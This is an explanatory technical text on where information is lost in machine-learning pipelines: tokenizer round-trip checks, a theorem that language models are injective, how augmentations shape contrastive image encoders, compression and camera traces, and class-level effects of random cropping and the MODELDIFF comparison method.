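Checking the tokenizer directly does reveal it. TokEval, Meister's software for evaluating tokenizers, runs 16 such checks, including whether all bytes are present and whether text stays the same when converted to tokens and back. Let T convert text to tokens and D convert tokens back to text. If D(T(x)) = x for every string x in a set, then no two strings in the set share the same tokens, because D would have to turn those tokens into both strings. If a string comes back changed, an auditor can tokenize the changed version as well. For example, if "10²" comes back as "102" and both give the same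 tokens, the model cannot distinguish the two strings.

### Why exact losses occur before the model

Once two strings have become different token sequences, a language model almost certainly keeps them distinct internally. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem concerns the representation at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. If s and s′ are different token sequences and r(s) is this representation for s, then r(s) ≠ r(s′) with probability one.

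The proof treats the model as a function of its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. For two fixed sequences, define

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the representations coincide. If all the model's components are smooth in a strong sense that mathematicians call real-analytic, so is h. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters for which the two representations differ, which rules out the first possibility. Randomly chosen starting parameters then have probability zero of making them coincide. A gradient-descent step can stretch or bend a region of parameter values, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without, except on a set that itself has no volume. The result therefore still holds after any finite number of training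 steps. It also covers all sequences up to a maximum length at once, because there are only finitely many pairs.

This is compatible with the fact that individual layers discard information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, because some of their components give the same output for different inputs. Those components can take any list of numbers as input, but a language model receives only sequences from a finite vocabulary. By the theorem, these sequences almost surely avoid the collisions.

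Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models. They compared the representations of 100,000 prompts in pairs, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no pair closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In a second test, they took the 10 prompts with the closest representations, added every possible next token to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. These tests matter because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Storing the models' weights at much lower precision produced no collisions either.

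They then recovered prompts from a model's internal states. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed state at that position, then keeps that token and moves on to the next. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's states, taking 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the state at every position, so the result doesn't show that anyone can efficiently recover a whole prompt from the last state alone.

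Together with the tokenizer T, the theorem gives a simple rule for two strings x and x′. With probability one,

r(T(x)) = r(T(x′)) exactly when T(x) = T(x′).

For these models, any exact loss must therefore happen before the first layer, during normalisation, tokenization or truncation. An auditor can look for it by comparing lists of token IDs, without running the model. The theorem doesn't cover T5 itself, because T5 has a separate encoder and uses ReLUs, which are not real-analytic. T5's bracket is lost regardless, because the tokenizer removes it before the model runs.

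The theorem does not establish whether the model uses a difference that it retains. Two representations can differ by a tiny amount and still lead to the same answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. Both distances are far above the threshold, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the typical distance between prompts. A model may therefore give the same advice about two tablets as about twenty, and only a paired test of its answers would reveal this.

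A tokenizer can also affect what a model learns even when it loses no information. Meister compared two tokenizers that differed only in whether a token could extend across a line break. Models trained with the one that always split at line breaks solved 21.6% of the Python problems, compared with 1.6% for the other. Retraining with a different random seed typically changes this score by about 6 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Meister also cites earlier work in which the way a tokenizer split numbers changed accuracy on mathematics by about 20%.

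Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe can't find some property of a prompt in a language model's last state, the information is still there in principle. They leave open whether a similar result holds for transformers that process images.

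## How augmentations decide what image encoders keep, from 2020

T5 loses the curly bracket in a fixed conversion, and an auditor can detect the loss by comparing token lists. Image encoders can lose information during training, where the loss is harder to see. Since about 2020, many developers have trained these encoders without labels, on pairs of altered copies of the same picture. The choice of alterations largely determines which details the encoder keeps. Other developers download the finished encoder, freeze it and build classifiers or search engines on its output, often for tasks its makers never considered.

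### Learning from two copies of one picture

Supervised training compares a model's output with a label, but self-supervised training has no labels, so the task has to come from the images themselves. SimCLR, a method from 2020, makes two randomly altered copies of each image, called views, and trains the encoder to give both views similar representations. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes how both views pass through the same encoder, and how a small network called a projector then turns each representation into a second list of numbers, which training uses to compute the loss. Developers usually discard the projector afterwards and keep the encoder.

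Similarity alone would be a poor objective, because an encoder that gives every image the same representation would satisfy it perfectly. Researchers call this failure collapse. SimCLR prevents it by also pushing apart the representations of different images. The loss for one view is

L = −ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))],

where s⁺ is the similarity between the two views of the same image, each s⁻ is the similarity to a view of some other image, and τ controls how much differences in similarity count. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are three other images, each with a similarity of 0.1. If s⁺ is 0.9, the loss is about 0.001. If s⁺ is 0.3, it is 0.34.

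The encoder has to pick out the other copy of an image from a set of pictures. It can use any feature that both copies share and that differs between images, but not one that the augmentation scrambles. Supervised augmentation also penalises differences between copies, as the variance decomposition showed, but its loss includes a term that rewards features that predict the label. Self-supervised training has no such term, so if the augmentation randomises colour, the loss does not reward the encoder for keeping the colour of a bird's plumage.

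Colour distortion became a standard augmentation mainly because it helped encoders recognise ImageNet classes, not because colour is unimportant. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, compared augmentations by how well a linear classifier could recognise those classes from the resulting representations. Random cropping combined with colour distortion stood out. The researchers conjectured that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder trained on crops alone can match them by colour without learning anything about objects. Distorting the colours prevents this shortcut, but it also trains the encoder to ignore colour.

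Later projects often inherited these settings. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), for example, used an existing implementation with its default flips, crops and colour changes.

### Content, style and a theorem

Under idealised conditions, it is possible to prove exactly what such training keeps. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, assume that every image x comes from a list of underlying factors z, such as an object's shape, position and colour, through a rendering function f. They divide the factors into two groups, z = (c, s). The "content" c consists of the factors that augmentation never changes, and the "style" s consists of those that it may change. If the original image is x = f(c, s), its altered copy is

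x̃ = f(c, s̃).

Each alteration changes only a random subset of the style factors, because a colour distortion, for instance, should not change an object's position.

The theorem concerns an encoder g with as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is the average squared distance between the representations of an image and its copy. H is entropy, which measures how widely the representations spread out, so subtracting it rewards spread and prevents collapse. The theorem states that any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies

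g(x) = h(c)

for some invertible function h. In other words, the representation contains all the information about the content and depends on nothing else. The result needs these assumptions:

- the rendering function is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so two different lists of factors never produce the same image
- the factors vary continuously, and practically every combination of them can occur
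- every style factor has some chance of changing, and its new value can fall anywhere in a region around the old one
- training has unlimited data and finds the best possible encoder

The first step of the proof is to find the lowest possible value of the loss. Entropy is greatest when the representations fill the space evenly. A suitable function of the content alone can achieve this, and it makes the first term of the loss zero because augmentation never changes the content. Any other encoder that reaches the minimum must also spread its outputs evenly and give both copies identical representations. If its output depended on a style factor, augmentation would sometimes change that factor, the two representations would differ, and the first term would be above zero. The output can therefore depend only on content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also show that a smooth function that spreads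 the content evenly over the space can't merge two different contents, so h is invertible.

SimCLR's loss approximates H without including it as a term. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) had analysed this kind of loss as two parts, one that rewards similarity between copies of an image and one that rewards spreading representations evenly. The second part estimates entropy when there are enough other images to compare against.

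Here "content" refers only to what the augmentation leaves unchanged, whatever its meaning. If a developer distorts colours, colour is style, even if someone later uses the encoder to sort ripe fruit from unripe. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the choice of augmentation implicitly determines what counts as content and what counts as style, and they urge particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging. In effect, a developer who picks a set of augmentations treats every change those augmentations make as irrelevant to all later tasks. Anything that both augmented copies of an image share counts as content, whether or not anyone wants the encoder to keep it.

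The theorem doesn't strictly cover flips, because mirroring changes a left arrow to exactly one other value rather than to values in a region around the original, which breaks the third assumption. But the first term of the loss still penalises any difference between the representations of an arrow and its mirror image.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on simulated data with five content factors and five style factors, then tried to predict each group of factors from the encoder's output. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than the average. With independent factors, R² was 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style. When they made the factors depend on one another, with style partly determined by content, R² was 0.99 for content and 0.80 for style. Much of the style could then be predicted from the content. Similarly, a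 probe might recover the colour pink from an encoder that recognises flamingos but ignores colour, because flamingos are usually pink. A paired test with a recoloured flamingo would reveal the invariance that the probe misses.

### What an encoder kept about seven rendered objects

To test common augmentations, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered pictures of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a cow, and recorded every factor behind each picture. They trained a ResNet18 encoder with eight outputs on differently altered copies. Simple classifiers and regressions then tried to recover the factors from those outputs. In this table, the score for class is accuracy, where guessing would give 0.14, and the other scores are R²:

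| Alterations used in training | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The encoder trained on small crops kept the background colour and almost none of the other properties in the table, as the SimCLR researchers had conjectured for crops without colour distortion.

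None of these alterations changes an object's class, so class is always content and the theorem implies that it should always be recoverable. But the scores were only 0.42 and 0.28, which means the theorem's conditions did not hold in practice. The researchers also made copies by changing the scene's settings and rendering it again. When only the hues changed, the classifier recovered the class perfectly. The researchers suggest that distorting pixels adds variation that the scenes don't have, such as rich combinations of colours, whereas each object in a scene has a single hue. The two copies then share extra features, and the encoder may store these instead of the class.

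The effects of two augmentations also don't add up. Colour distortion removed hue, as expected, but adding it to large crops raised the score for rotation from 0.02 to 0.74 and the score for position from 0.09 to 0.59. Part of this increase may come from the object's class, because position and rotation depend on class in these scenes. But the spotlight's position didn't depend on class, and its score also rose, from 0.21 to 0.59. An auditor therefore can't work out an encoder's invariances by considering each augmentation separately.

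The results also depend on which layer the auditor measures. Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated the tests on 100 numbers that the network computes just before its final projection. With colour distortion alone, the score for class was 0.71 there and 0.42 at the output. With small crops and colour distortion, the score for background hue was 0.58 there and 0.02 at the output. Developers usually discard the projection, so testing its output can overstate what a later system will be unable to detect.

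These are simple synthetic scenes, but the researchers report a similar trend, with some caveats, on more than a million real photographs of objects that a robotic arm moved.

### Encoders that keep several kinds of sensitivity

A developer who knows the task can leave out an augmentation that harms it. In *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021), colour distortion somewhat improved classification of northern lights images but made the representations worse for clustering and other uses, so the researchers dropped it. The developer of a general-purpose encoder can't make this choice for each later task because those tasks aren't known in advance.

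*What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much accuracy can drop when one augmentation is added. The paper trained encoders on 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo, a method similar to SimCLR. A linear classifier then used only the frozen representation to predict which of four orientations a picture was in. With the usual augmentations, it was right 61.1% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Adding random rotation to the training lowered this to 43.3%, and lowered accuracy on object classes from 81.0% to 79.4%. Rotating both copies of a picture by the same angle, so that the encoder never had to match different orientations, raised orientation accuracy only to 45.5% and lowered object accuracy further, to 78.1%.

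Their alternative, Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning (LooC), attaches several projectors to one encoder. With rotation and colour distortion as the two augmentations, it works like this:

1. Make a reference view of an image, with a random rotation and a random colour change.
2. Make three more views of the same image: one with a new rotation and new colours, one with the same rotation but new colours, and one with the same colours but a new rotation.
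3. Train one projector to match the reference with the first of these views, which requires ignoring both rotation and colour.
4. Train a second projector to match the reference only with the view that has the same rotation, and to treat the other views as if they showed different images. This requires information about rotation.
5. Train a third projector in the same way for colour.

All three projectors take the same representation as input, so the encoder has to keep information about rotation and colour even though the first projector discards it. With rotation as the added augmentation, LooC reached 65.2% on the orientation task and 80.2% on object classification.

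The gains were larger on tasks that depend on fine detail. On iNaturalist, which covers 1,010 species, the ordinary MoCo encoder scored 36.2% and LooC with both colour and rotation scored 44.0%. A variant that joins features from all the projectors scored 46.1%. Xiao and colleagues also found that LooC with both augmentations scored 79.2% on the original 100 classes, below MoCo's 81.0%, although the joined variant closed this gap. With rotation alone, LooC did better than MoCo on objects photographed from unusual viewpoints (34.2% against 29.2%) but worse on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage (42.7% against 48.2%).

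LooC preserves information only about the changes that have their own projector. In these experiments, cropping, mirroring and blurring had none, so training still pushed the encoder to represent a left arrow and a right arrow the same way.

Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026), in *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)*, go further and train a separate encoder for appearance. Their motivating example is self-driving, where rain streaks and reflections on a wet road are signs of poor grip, not noise. The content encoder learns to match copies of a scene even when a generator has given one the look of another picture. The style encoder summarises colour, contrast and texture at several scales, and the generator uses this summary to change the look of other pictures. The style encoder must also predict hidden parts of its summary from the rest, which favours regular features, such as the haze typical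 of fog, over accidental ones, such as the position of each raindrop. When the researchers removed this requirement in a smaller experiment, the average score for recognising weather fell from 93.4% to 87.9%.

The main tests used frozen encoders and small classifiers. This table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found:

| Encoder | Weather, 12 attributes | Melanoma |
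|---|---|---|
| ST-STORM, style | 97.1% | 94.3% |
| MoCo-v3 | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| ST-STORM, content | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| I-JEPA | 87.3% | 92.0% |

The content encoder did worse than MoCo-v3 on weather, as one would expect if training on restyled copies made it more invariant to appearance. I-JEPA's low score is more surprising, because it learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, without aligning augmented copies. Ouattara and colleagues argue that such prediction also favours stable features over fine photographic detail. If they are right, removing augmentations from training doesn't guarantee that an encoder will keep information about appearance. The comparison can't settle this, because the encoders also differ in architecture. The melanoma result is weaker evidence than the weather result, since the lead over MoCo-v3 is 1.7 points on 1,000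 test images.

Keeping appearance separately did not harm object recognition. On ImageNet, with all training labels, the content encoder reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for MoCo-v3. Combining the content and style representations raised accuracy to 78.4%, so appearance seems useful even for a task researchers usually treat as a matter of content.

### Traces of compression and cameras

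Two copies of a photograph share both the scene and traces of how the photograph was taken and stored. JPEG compression, the usual way of storing photographs, leaves faint patterns in the pixels, and so do a camera's lens, sensor and software. By the definition above, these patterns are content unless the augmentation disturbs them.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such traces in 47 encoders. These were either supervised on ImageNet, self-supervised, or, like CLIP, trained to match pictures with their captions. To test for traces of compression, the researchers saved each training image with one of six JPEG settings chosen at random, then trained a linear probe on the frozen encoder's output to identify the setting. With the best image-text encoders, the probe was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17%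 for guessing, and it did equally well on sharpening and resizing. Self-supervised encoders generally contained the weakest traces.

Camera type is harder to test, because people use different cameras for different subjects, so a probe may identify a camera from the subject of the picture, such as a bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Probes still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time for every image-text encoder, and more than 30% for some. No self-supervised encoder passed 30%.

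The traces also affected image retrieval. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner in a collection by similarity. Some encoders succeeded almost every time when the other pictures in the collection came from the partner's type of camera. Their success rate could fall below 85% when those pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. In the failed cases, the encoder ranked a picture of something else above a nearly identical picture of the right scene, apparently because the wrong picture came from a similar camera.

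Ramos and colleagues suspected that augmentation explains the difference between the groups. Self-supervised training alters images heavily, whereas image-text training usually alters them little. To test this, they trained a CLIP-type model on 15 million pictures with and without colour changes, random greyscale and blur. The augmentations greatly reduced the traces of compression and other processing, and reduced camera traces less consistently. JPEG compression was not one of these augmentations, so a developer reading the configuration file would find no mention of it, even though the encoder had learned to ignore it.

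Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another image-text encoder, contains weaker traces of compression than CLIP even though neither was trained with heavy augmentation. Ramos and colleagues could not identify the cause, partly because companies often keep their training data private and retraining such models is expensive.

### Why encoders learn the traces

Training with labels or captions rewards an encoder for keeping compression traces that help predict the label or caption. *Invisible Shortcuts* tests this by linking compression to class in ImageNet. It assigns each of the 1,000 classes one of 22 JPEG settings, then saves each training image with its class's setting with probability p and with a random setting otherwise. At p = 0, the setting is unrelated to the class, and at p = 100%, every image in a class has the same setting.

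A linear probe on the resulting ResNet50 recovered compression settings more accurately as p rose. At p = 0, the probe's accuracy was close to guessing, and lower than on a network trained on the original ImageNet files. The original files must therefore contain a natural link between compression and class. The researchers measured this link at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that even a very weak correlation can leave a detectable trace. The artificial link also made the network more sensitive to resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, even though the researchers had manipulated only compression.

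Strong artificial links lowered accuracy on ordinary test images but raised it on test images with the same link. A developer who takes training and test images from the same source would therefore get a better score from a network that relies more on compression.

Camera settings gave a similar result. Long focal lengths are more common in pictures with captions about football, for instance, than in pictures of plots of land. The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures in which the link between subject and camera settings was strong, natural or weak. Camera type most easily misled encoders trained on the strongly linked set, and tended to mislead those trained on the weakly linked set the least.

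Self-supervised training uses neither labels nor captions, so these links affect it less. Self-supervised encoders still contain some traces, and *Invisible Shortcuts* attributes this to the traces being useful for matching two copies of the same image. Matching crops by colour is the same kind of shortcut.

### Removing the traces

The researchers then tried to remove the traces from networks trained on ordinary ImageNet files. They started with a standard training recipe that already included several augmentations. Removing any one of these usually made the network more sensitive to compression and cameras. Adding blur reduced its sensitivity to processing but had little effect on camera traces. Adding colour changes, greyscale and blur together reduced both.

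Their second method adds one linear layer on top of a finished encoder and trains it against a classifier that predicts the JPEG setting from the layer's output. The classifier is trained first, then the layer is adjusted so that the classifier can no longer predict the setting, and the two steps repeat ten times. Another loss term keeps the new representation close to the old one.

The table compares these methods on a ResNet50. The "gap" columns measure how much a nuisance change can affect object recognition. For compression and resizing, the researchers labelled each test image by its nearest neighbours, once when images of the correct class shared its processing and once when images of the wrong classes did. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two, in percentage points. The camera gap is a similar difference in the task of finding a photograph's partner.

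| Training | Probe accuracy, compression | Object accuracy | Compression gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| With colour changes, greyscale and blur | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| With the added layer | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| With both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The augmentations cut all three gaps by about half, but the probe's accuracy stayed well above the 17% expected from guessing. Much of the information about compression was still in the representation but had less influence on the result. An auditor who ran only the probe would underestimate the improvement. The added layer learned from compression alone but also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type, so these traces probably have something in common.

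Each method lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar images the augmentations raised accuracy, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renderings and other unusual depictions of ImageNet objects, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. These gains would make sense if the network had relied partly on links between file history and class, since drawings are unlikely to have the same links. But the augmentations also make a network less dependent on colour, which would also help with sketches, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing traces. The added layer is better evidence because it leaves the encoder's training unchanged. It helped many encoders on unfamiliar images, especially the encoders with the strongest traces, but sometimes hurt DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder whose traces were already weak.

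### When the traces are useful

Whether compression is a nuisance depends on the task. Detecting AI-generated images requires an encoder that responds to faint patterns in the pixels, and other researchers had found that CLIP's frozen representations work well for this. *Invisible Shortcuts* suggests that CLIP's sensitivity to file history is part of the reason.

To test this, the researchers used the ResNet50 networks with artificial links between compression and class. They labelled each test picture as real or generated according to its nearest neighbour. The network trained on ordinary files averaged 57.3% accuracy over 19 sets of pictures, not much better than guessing. The networks with stronger compression traces did noticeably better overall, but the benefit varied between generators, and accuracy hardly changed on pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E. All of these networks are weak detectors,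 so the result supports the explanation for CLIP but doesn't establish how much of CLIP's ability comes from such traces.

A developer who adds blur and colour distortion to make a classifier more reliable may therefore make the same encoder worse at detecting generated images, and a test of object recognition would not reveal the loss. The added layer avoids this problem because it leaves the original encoder unchanged, so a team can use the layer's output to recognise objects and the encoder's own output to detect generated images.

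## Comparing models trained with and without one choice, from 2022

The most direct way to find out what a pipeline step did to a model is to retrain the model with only that step changed. Two training runs never produce quite the same model, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random, so researchers train each version several times and compare the averages. The experiments that linked JPEG settings to ImageNet classes had this design, and other researchers have used it to study random cropping.

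### Average accuracy rises while some classes lose

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and varied the smallest share of a picture that a random crop could keep, from 100% (no cropping) down to the usual 8%. They averaged 20 runs at each setting. Allowing tighter crops raised average accuracy but lowered it for some classes. Accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

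For each class, they also tested the hypothesis that cropping raises accuracy, and they rejected it at 99% confidence for 2.6% of classes. If cropping had made no difference to any class, they would have rejected it for about 1% by chance. The result depends on the architecture, since they rejected the hypothesis for 0.7% of classes with a small vision transformer and for none with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

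Like cropping, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has this effect, even though it does not depend on what the pictures show. For 15.3% of classes, the test on ResNet-50 rejected the hypothesis that weight decay helps. The losses can also carry over to later tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze their networks and trained a linear classifier on iNaturalist's 10,000 classes. In an extreme case, adding random crops to the original ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one of these classes from 70% to 30%.

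### How much of the loss comes from the labels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) replied in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* that ambiguous labels explain much of the loss. ImageNet gives each picture one label even when several would be correct, as with its separate classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The researchers rescored the models with newer labels that human annotators had checked and that allow several correct answers per picture.

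With the original labels, the 50 worst-hit classes lost about 5 percentage points on average between their best crop setting and the usual one. With the newer labels, they lost about 1 point. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. For barn spiders, the usual crop setting was the best one.

A model that treats "sunglass" and "sunglasses" alike has no blind spot, because the correct answer is the same for both. But other confusions were real mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions in the worst-hit classes, leaving out animals because their labels contain more errors:

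| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically the same class | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

The measure probably overstates the losses a little. It is a class's highest accuracy at any setting minus its accuracy at the usual setting, so it can never be negative, and random variation alone makes it positive.

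### Why the repair belongs to the other class

A tight crop of a car may show little more than a wheel, but the training label is still "car". ImageNet also has a class for wheels, so the model is trained on similar pictures under two labels and may learn to answer "car" for pictures of wheels as well as pictures of cars.

Such crops are common. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, used the standard settings to draw 100 random crops from each of 50,000 pictures, and compared them with boxes marking the labelled objects. Of these crops, 8% missed the object completely, and only 23.5% matched the box well, meaning that the overlap was more than half of the total area covered by the crop and the box. Some of the other crops are not misleading, because a close-up of a large object also scores low on this measure.

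Balestriero and colleagues tried switching off random crops for the classes that lost accuracy, but this did not help. They suggested that cropping most classes biases the whole model, which also affects the classes without crops. Kirichenko and colleagues offer a more specific explanation: the harmful pictures come from a different class, so a developer who wants to improve accuracy on "wheel" has to change the crops of "car".

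An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the two classes have equally many pictures, and one kind of close-up makes up 6% of the training crops labelled "wheel" and 8% of those labelled "car". The best prediction for such a close-up gives "car" a probability of 8/14, or 57%. If the developer stops cropping the wheel pictures, the 6% might fall to 4%, which would raise the probability of "car" to 67%. If the developer instead uses milder crops for cars, so that the 8% falls to 2%, the probability of "car" drops to 25%.

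Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for classes that models wrongly gave as answers more often when crops were tighter. For each of the 50 classes with the largest increase, they chose the crop setting that minimised the sum of two errors: pictures of the class that the model missed, and other pictures that it assigned to the class. They then trained new networks:

| Training | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 classes |
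|---|---|---|---|
| Usual crops (at least 8% of the picture) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild crops (at least 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for the classes that lose accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted crops for 50 often wrongly chosen classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The adjusted crops recovered almost half of the loss with little harm to the other classes, while switching off crops for the losing classes made results on those classes much worse. This is good evidence for the mechanism. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers apparently chose the settings and measured the result on the same pictures.

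Another repair keeps the crops and changes the labels. Yun and colleagues used a stronger classifier to label each region of every training picture, then trained on labels that matched each crop's contents. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9%. However, a model trained this way may also miss what the labeling classifier misses.

### Telling a real loss from chance

Comparing one model trained with a choice to one trained without it can be very misleading for single classes. Suppose a class's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two averages of n runs each then has a standard deviation of

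4 × √(2/n),

which is 5.7 points for one run, 2.5 for five and 1.3 for twenty. With one run per version and 1,000 classes, about 25 classes would seem to lose 11 points or more even if the choice had no effect. More runs do not remove every source of error, either. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a single picture is worth 2 points.

Bouchacourt and colleagues published results for single classes alongside their measurements of invariance. They trained five ResNet18 networks with random crops and five without, which gives 25 pairs. Crops lowered accuracy on about 12% of classes in an average pair, but only 17 classes did worse in more than 70% of the pairs, including these:

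| Class | Pairs in which crops lowered accuracy | Average loss in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 100% | 22.0 points |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | 100% | 21.2 points |
| Palace | 100% | 4.4 points |
| Academic gown | 92% | 13.6 points |
| Barn spider | 80% | 7.7 points |
| Fountain pen | 72% | 5.2 points |

The evidence is much stronger for some of these classes than for others. The 25 pairs come from only ten networks, five with crops and five without. Of the 252 ways the two groups can be ordered by accuracy, only one puts all five networks with crops last. A class on which crops have no effect would therefore reach 100% by chance about 0.4% of the time, but it would reach 72% or more about 15% of the time. The fountain pen result could easily be due to chance, while the 22-point loss on cassette players almost certainly is not.

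Bouchacourt and colleagues found no pattern in the names of the 17 classes, but the later work on labels explains at least part of the list. ImageNet has a second class, "maillot, tank suit", that is practically the same as "maillot", and gowns often appear with mortarboards. An auditor who finds a large loss should therefore look at the misclassified pictures before calling it a blind spot.

### Finding a difference that nobody suspected

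Measuring accuracy by class reveals only differences that change a model's answers, and it groups them only by existing class. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that compares how two ways of training use the same training images, without requiring a prior guess about what the difference might be.

The method begins by estimating how much each training picture matters to each test picture. The researchers train many models on random halves of the training set, and record how confidently each model classifies test picture x. They then fit a linear formula,

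f(x, S′) ≈ θₓ · 1_S′,

where f(x, S′) is the average result after training on the subset S′, and 1_S′ is a list with a 1 for every training picture in S′ and a 0 for every other. The list of weights θₓ is called a datamodel. If the weight for a certain training picture is 0.3, including that picture raises the score on x by about 0.3. The fit also penalises large weights, which sets many of them to zero.

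Each test picture gets one datamodel for each way of training. The researchers scale both to length 1 and subtract from the first the part that points in the same direction as the second:

r = θ⁽¹⁾ − (θ⁽¹⁾ · θ⁽²⁾) θ⁽²⁾.

The residual r shows which training pictures matter under the first method but not the second. Suppose a test picture shows a spider, and the only two training pictures show a web and a spider's body. If the datamodels are θ⁽¹⁾ = (0.8, 0.6) and θ⁽²⁾ = (0, 1), their dot product is 0.6 and the residual is (0.8, 0). Both methods rely on the body, but only the first relies on the web.

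A residual for one test picture may be noise, so the next step looks for patterns that many test pictures share. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the residuals vary most. Each direction u is a weighted combination of training pictures. To check that u separates the two methods, the researchers compute

Δ(u) = ‖Θ⁽¹⁾u‖² − ‖Θ⁽²⁾u‖²,

where the rows of Θ⁽¹⁾ and Θ⁽²⁾ are the datamodels of all test pictures. If the linear formula were exact, Δ(u) would equal the difference in how strongly the two kinds of model react when the training pictures in u become more or less common.

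The researchers then look at the test pictures whose residuals align best with u and try to work out what feature they share. To test their hypothesis, they add the suspected feature to all test pictures and measure how much this changes the confidence of the models trained each way.

### Spider webs and polka dots

In one comparison, Shah and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise 17 kinds of animal, with and without standard data augmentation (random crops and flips). Average accuracy was 89% with augmentation and 81% without, so most developers would choose augmentation without looking further.

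One direction picked out test pictures of spiders on webs, and another picked out salamanders with yellow polka dots. The researchers overlaid a web at 30% opacity on all test pictures. Confidence in "spider" rose by an average of 11 percentage points across 500 models trained with augmentation, and by 1 point across 500 trained without it. Polka dots at the same opacity raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points without. Both edits also had larger effects on models trained with tighter crops, which suggests that the crops, not the flips, were responsible.

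Comparing the models' answers might not have exposed this. Shah and colleagues removed every test picture on which the two kinds of model usually disagreed, and their method still found almost exactly the same two directions.

Augmentation made models more sensitive to the webs and dots. To find cues it made them ignore, an auditor can reverse the subtraction and look for training pictures that matter only to models trained without augmentation. A second comparison shows how a choice can remove a cue, using networks trained with and without ImageNet pretraining to tell land birds from water birds. Adding a small yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 points in networks trained from scratch but slightly lowered it in pretrained ones, so pretraining had removed a reliance on yellow. Shah and colleagues regard this as an improvement, but someone who later wants to identify yellow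 species might not. Pretraining also made human faces a cue, and adding one to the background raised confidence in "landbird" by up to 4 points.

Even training settings that seem unrelated to picture content can affect how a network responds to it. In a third comparison, a patch with two rectangles raised confidence in "truck" by 7 points in networks trained with a low learning rate and large batches, and by 2 points in networks trained with a high learning rate and small batches.

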